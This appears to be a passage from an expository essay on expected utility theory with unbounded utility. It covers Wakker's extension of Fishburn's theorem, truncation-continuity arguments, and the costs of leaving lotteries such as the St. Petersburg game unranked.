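1. If $p$ has both a lowest and a highest prize, the proof by bands of utility gives $V(p) = E_u(p)$.
2. If $p$ has a lowest prize, it is at least as good as simple lotteries whose expected utilities come as close to $E_u(p)$ as we like, so $V(p) \ge E_u(p)$. If it has a highest prize, then $V(p) \le E_u(p)$.
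3. Suppose $V(p) > E_u(p)$ for some other lottery $p$. Choose a simple lottery $r$ with a value between the two. By truncation-continuity, some capped version of $p$ is better than $r$. But the capped version has a highest prize, so by step 2 its value is at most its expected utility, which is at most $E_u(p)$. It can't be better than $r$.
4. Raising the lowest prizes instead rules out $V(p) < E_u(p)$.

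A separate argument shows that $E_u(p)$ can't be undefined, which could otherwise happen when both gains and losses are unlimited.

The set of lotteries must contain the simple lotteries and enough capped versions of its other members, but it doesn't have to contain every mixture. Wakker shows that no hidden bound on utility remains with an example where $u(x) = x$ on the whole line. In this example, the set consists of the simple lotteries, any choice of lotteries with a finite average payout, and their capped versions, so it can include the normal distributions.

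Wakker uses preferences to decide which lotteries a person has preferences about, and avoids circularity by building up the set in stages. The set starts with simple lotteries, then adds those with bounded range. Next, it adds a lottery with a lowest prize but no highest one if some simple lottery is better than every simple lottery that the new lottery dominates. With the running curve, the Pareto lottery with exponent 1.5 meets this condition, because a sure 4,000 dollars is better than all its capped versions. The St. Petersburg game does not, because its capped versions eventually become better than any simple lottery. Lotteries without a lowest or highest prize enter last, if their truncated versions are already in the set.

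According to Spinu and Wakker, Fishburn's theorem for countably additive lotteries implies the results of Delbaen and colleagues for bounded ranges and growth functions. Wakker's theorem extends Fishburn's to finitely additive lotteries and to sets that don't contain every mixture. In 2010 Igor Kopylov proved a counterpart for acts without given probabilities. It also covers lotteries, since we can treat a lottery as an act whose result depends on a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

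### The price of leaving lotteries unranked

In each of these theorems, the person has no preference between the St. Petersburg game and a sure 1,000 dollars. Wakker attributes the bound on utility in Savage's theory to completeness and thinks it is the right axiom to relax. He proves a version of Savage's theorem with unbounded utility that relaxes only one of Savage's postulates, completeness over all acts. This supports his view, but giving up the Archimedean axiom or countable independence also avoids the contradiction, so completeness isn't the only axiom that could be responsible.

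*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) takes the first route and values the St. Petersburg game at an infinite number from the hyperreals, an extended number system. A half chance of playing the game is then worth half as much as the game, a comparison that isn't possible in the restricted theories. But any chance, however small, of a sufficiently large infinite prize beats the game, which violates the Archimedean axiom.

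Leaving lotteries unranked has two further drawbacks. First, the set of lotteries a person can rank depends on their utility, as the Pareto example showed. Only lotteries with bounded range can be ranked under every nondecreasing utility. Second, a small chance of an unranked lottery can make an otherwise ordinary option unranked. For example, a sure 60,000 dollars mixed with a one-in-a-million chance of the St. Petersburg game has infinite expected utility, so it is unranked too. Someone who can't rule out such a prize, whichever option they choose, would have no preferences between any of their options.

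Wakker suggests recovering some comparisons by adding up the differences between two options instead of comparing two totals, as growth theorists sometimes do, but he leaves this to future research. For lotteries with probabilities $F(x)$ and $G(x)$ of paying $x$ or less, the difference in expected utility is the integral of $G(x) - F(x)$ with respect to $u$, which can be finite even if both expected utilities are infinite. With the running curve, adding 1,000 dollars to every prize of the St. Petersburg game adds about 1.48 units of utility, so the improved game is better. If two options include the same chance of playing the game, that chance cancels out, so a sure 60 is still better than a sure 40 when each comes with a one-in-a-million chance of playing. The game and a sure 1,000 dollars remain unranked, because the difference between them is infinite. If we counted an infinite difference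 as a preference, the game would be better than every sure amount, and the Archimedean axiom would fail again.
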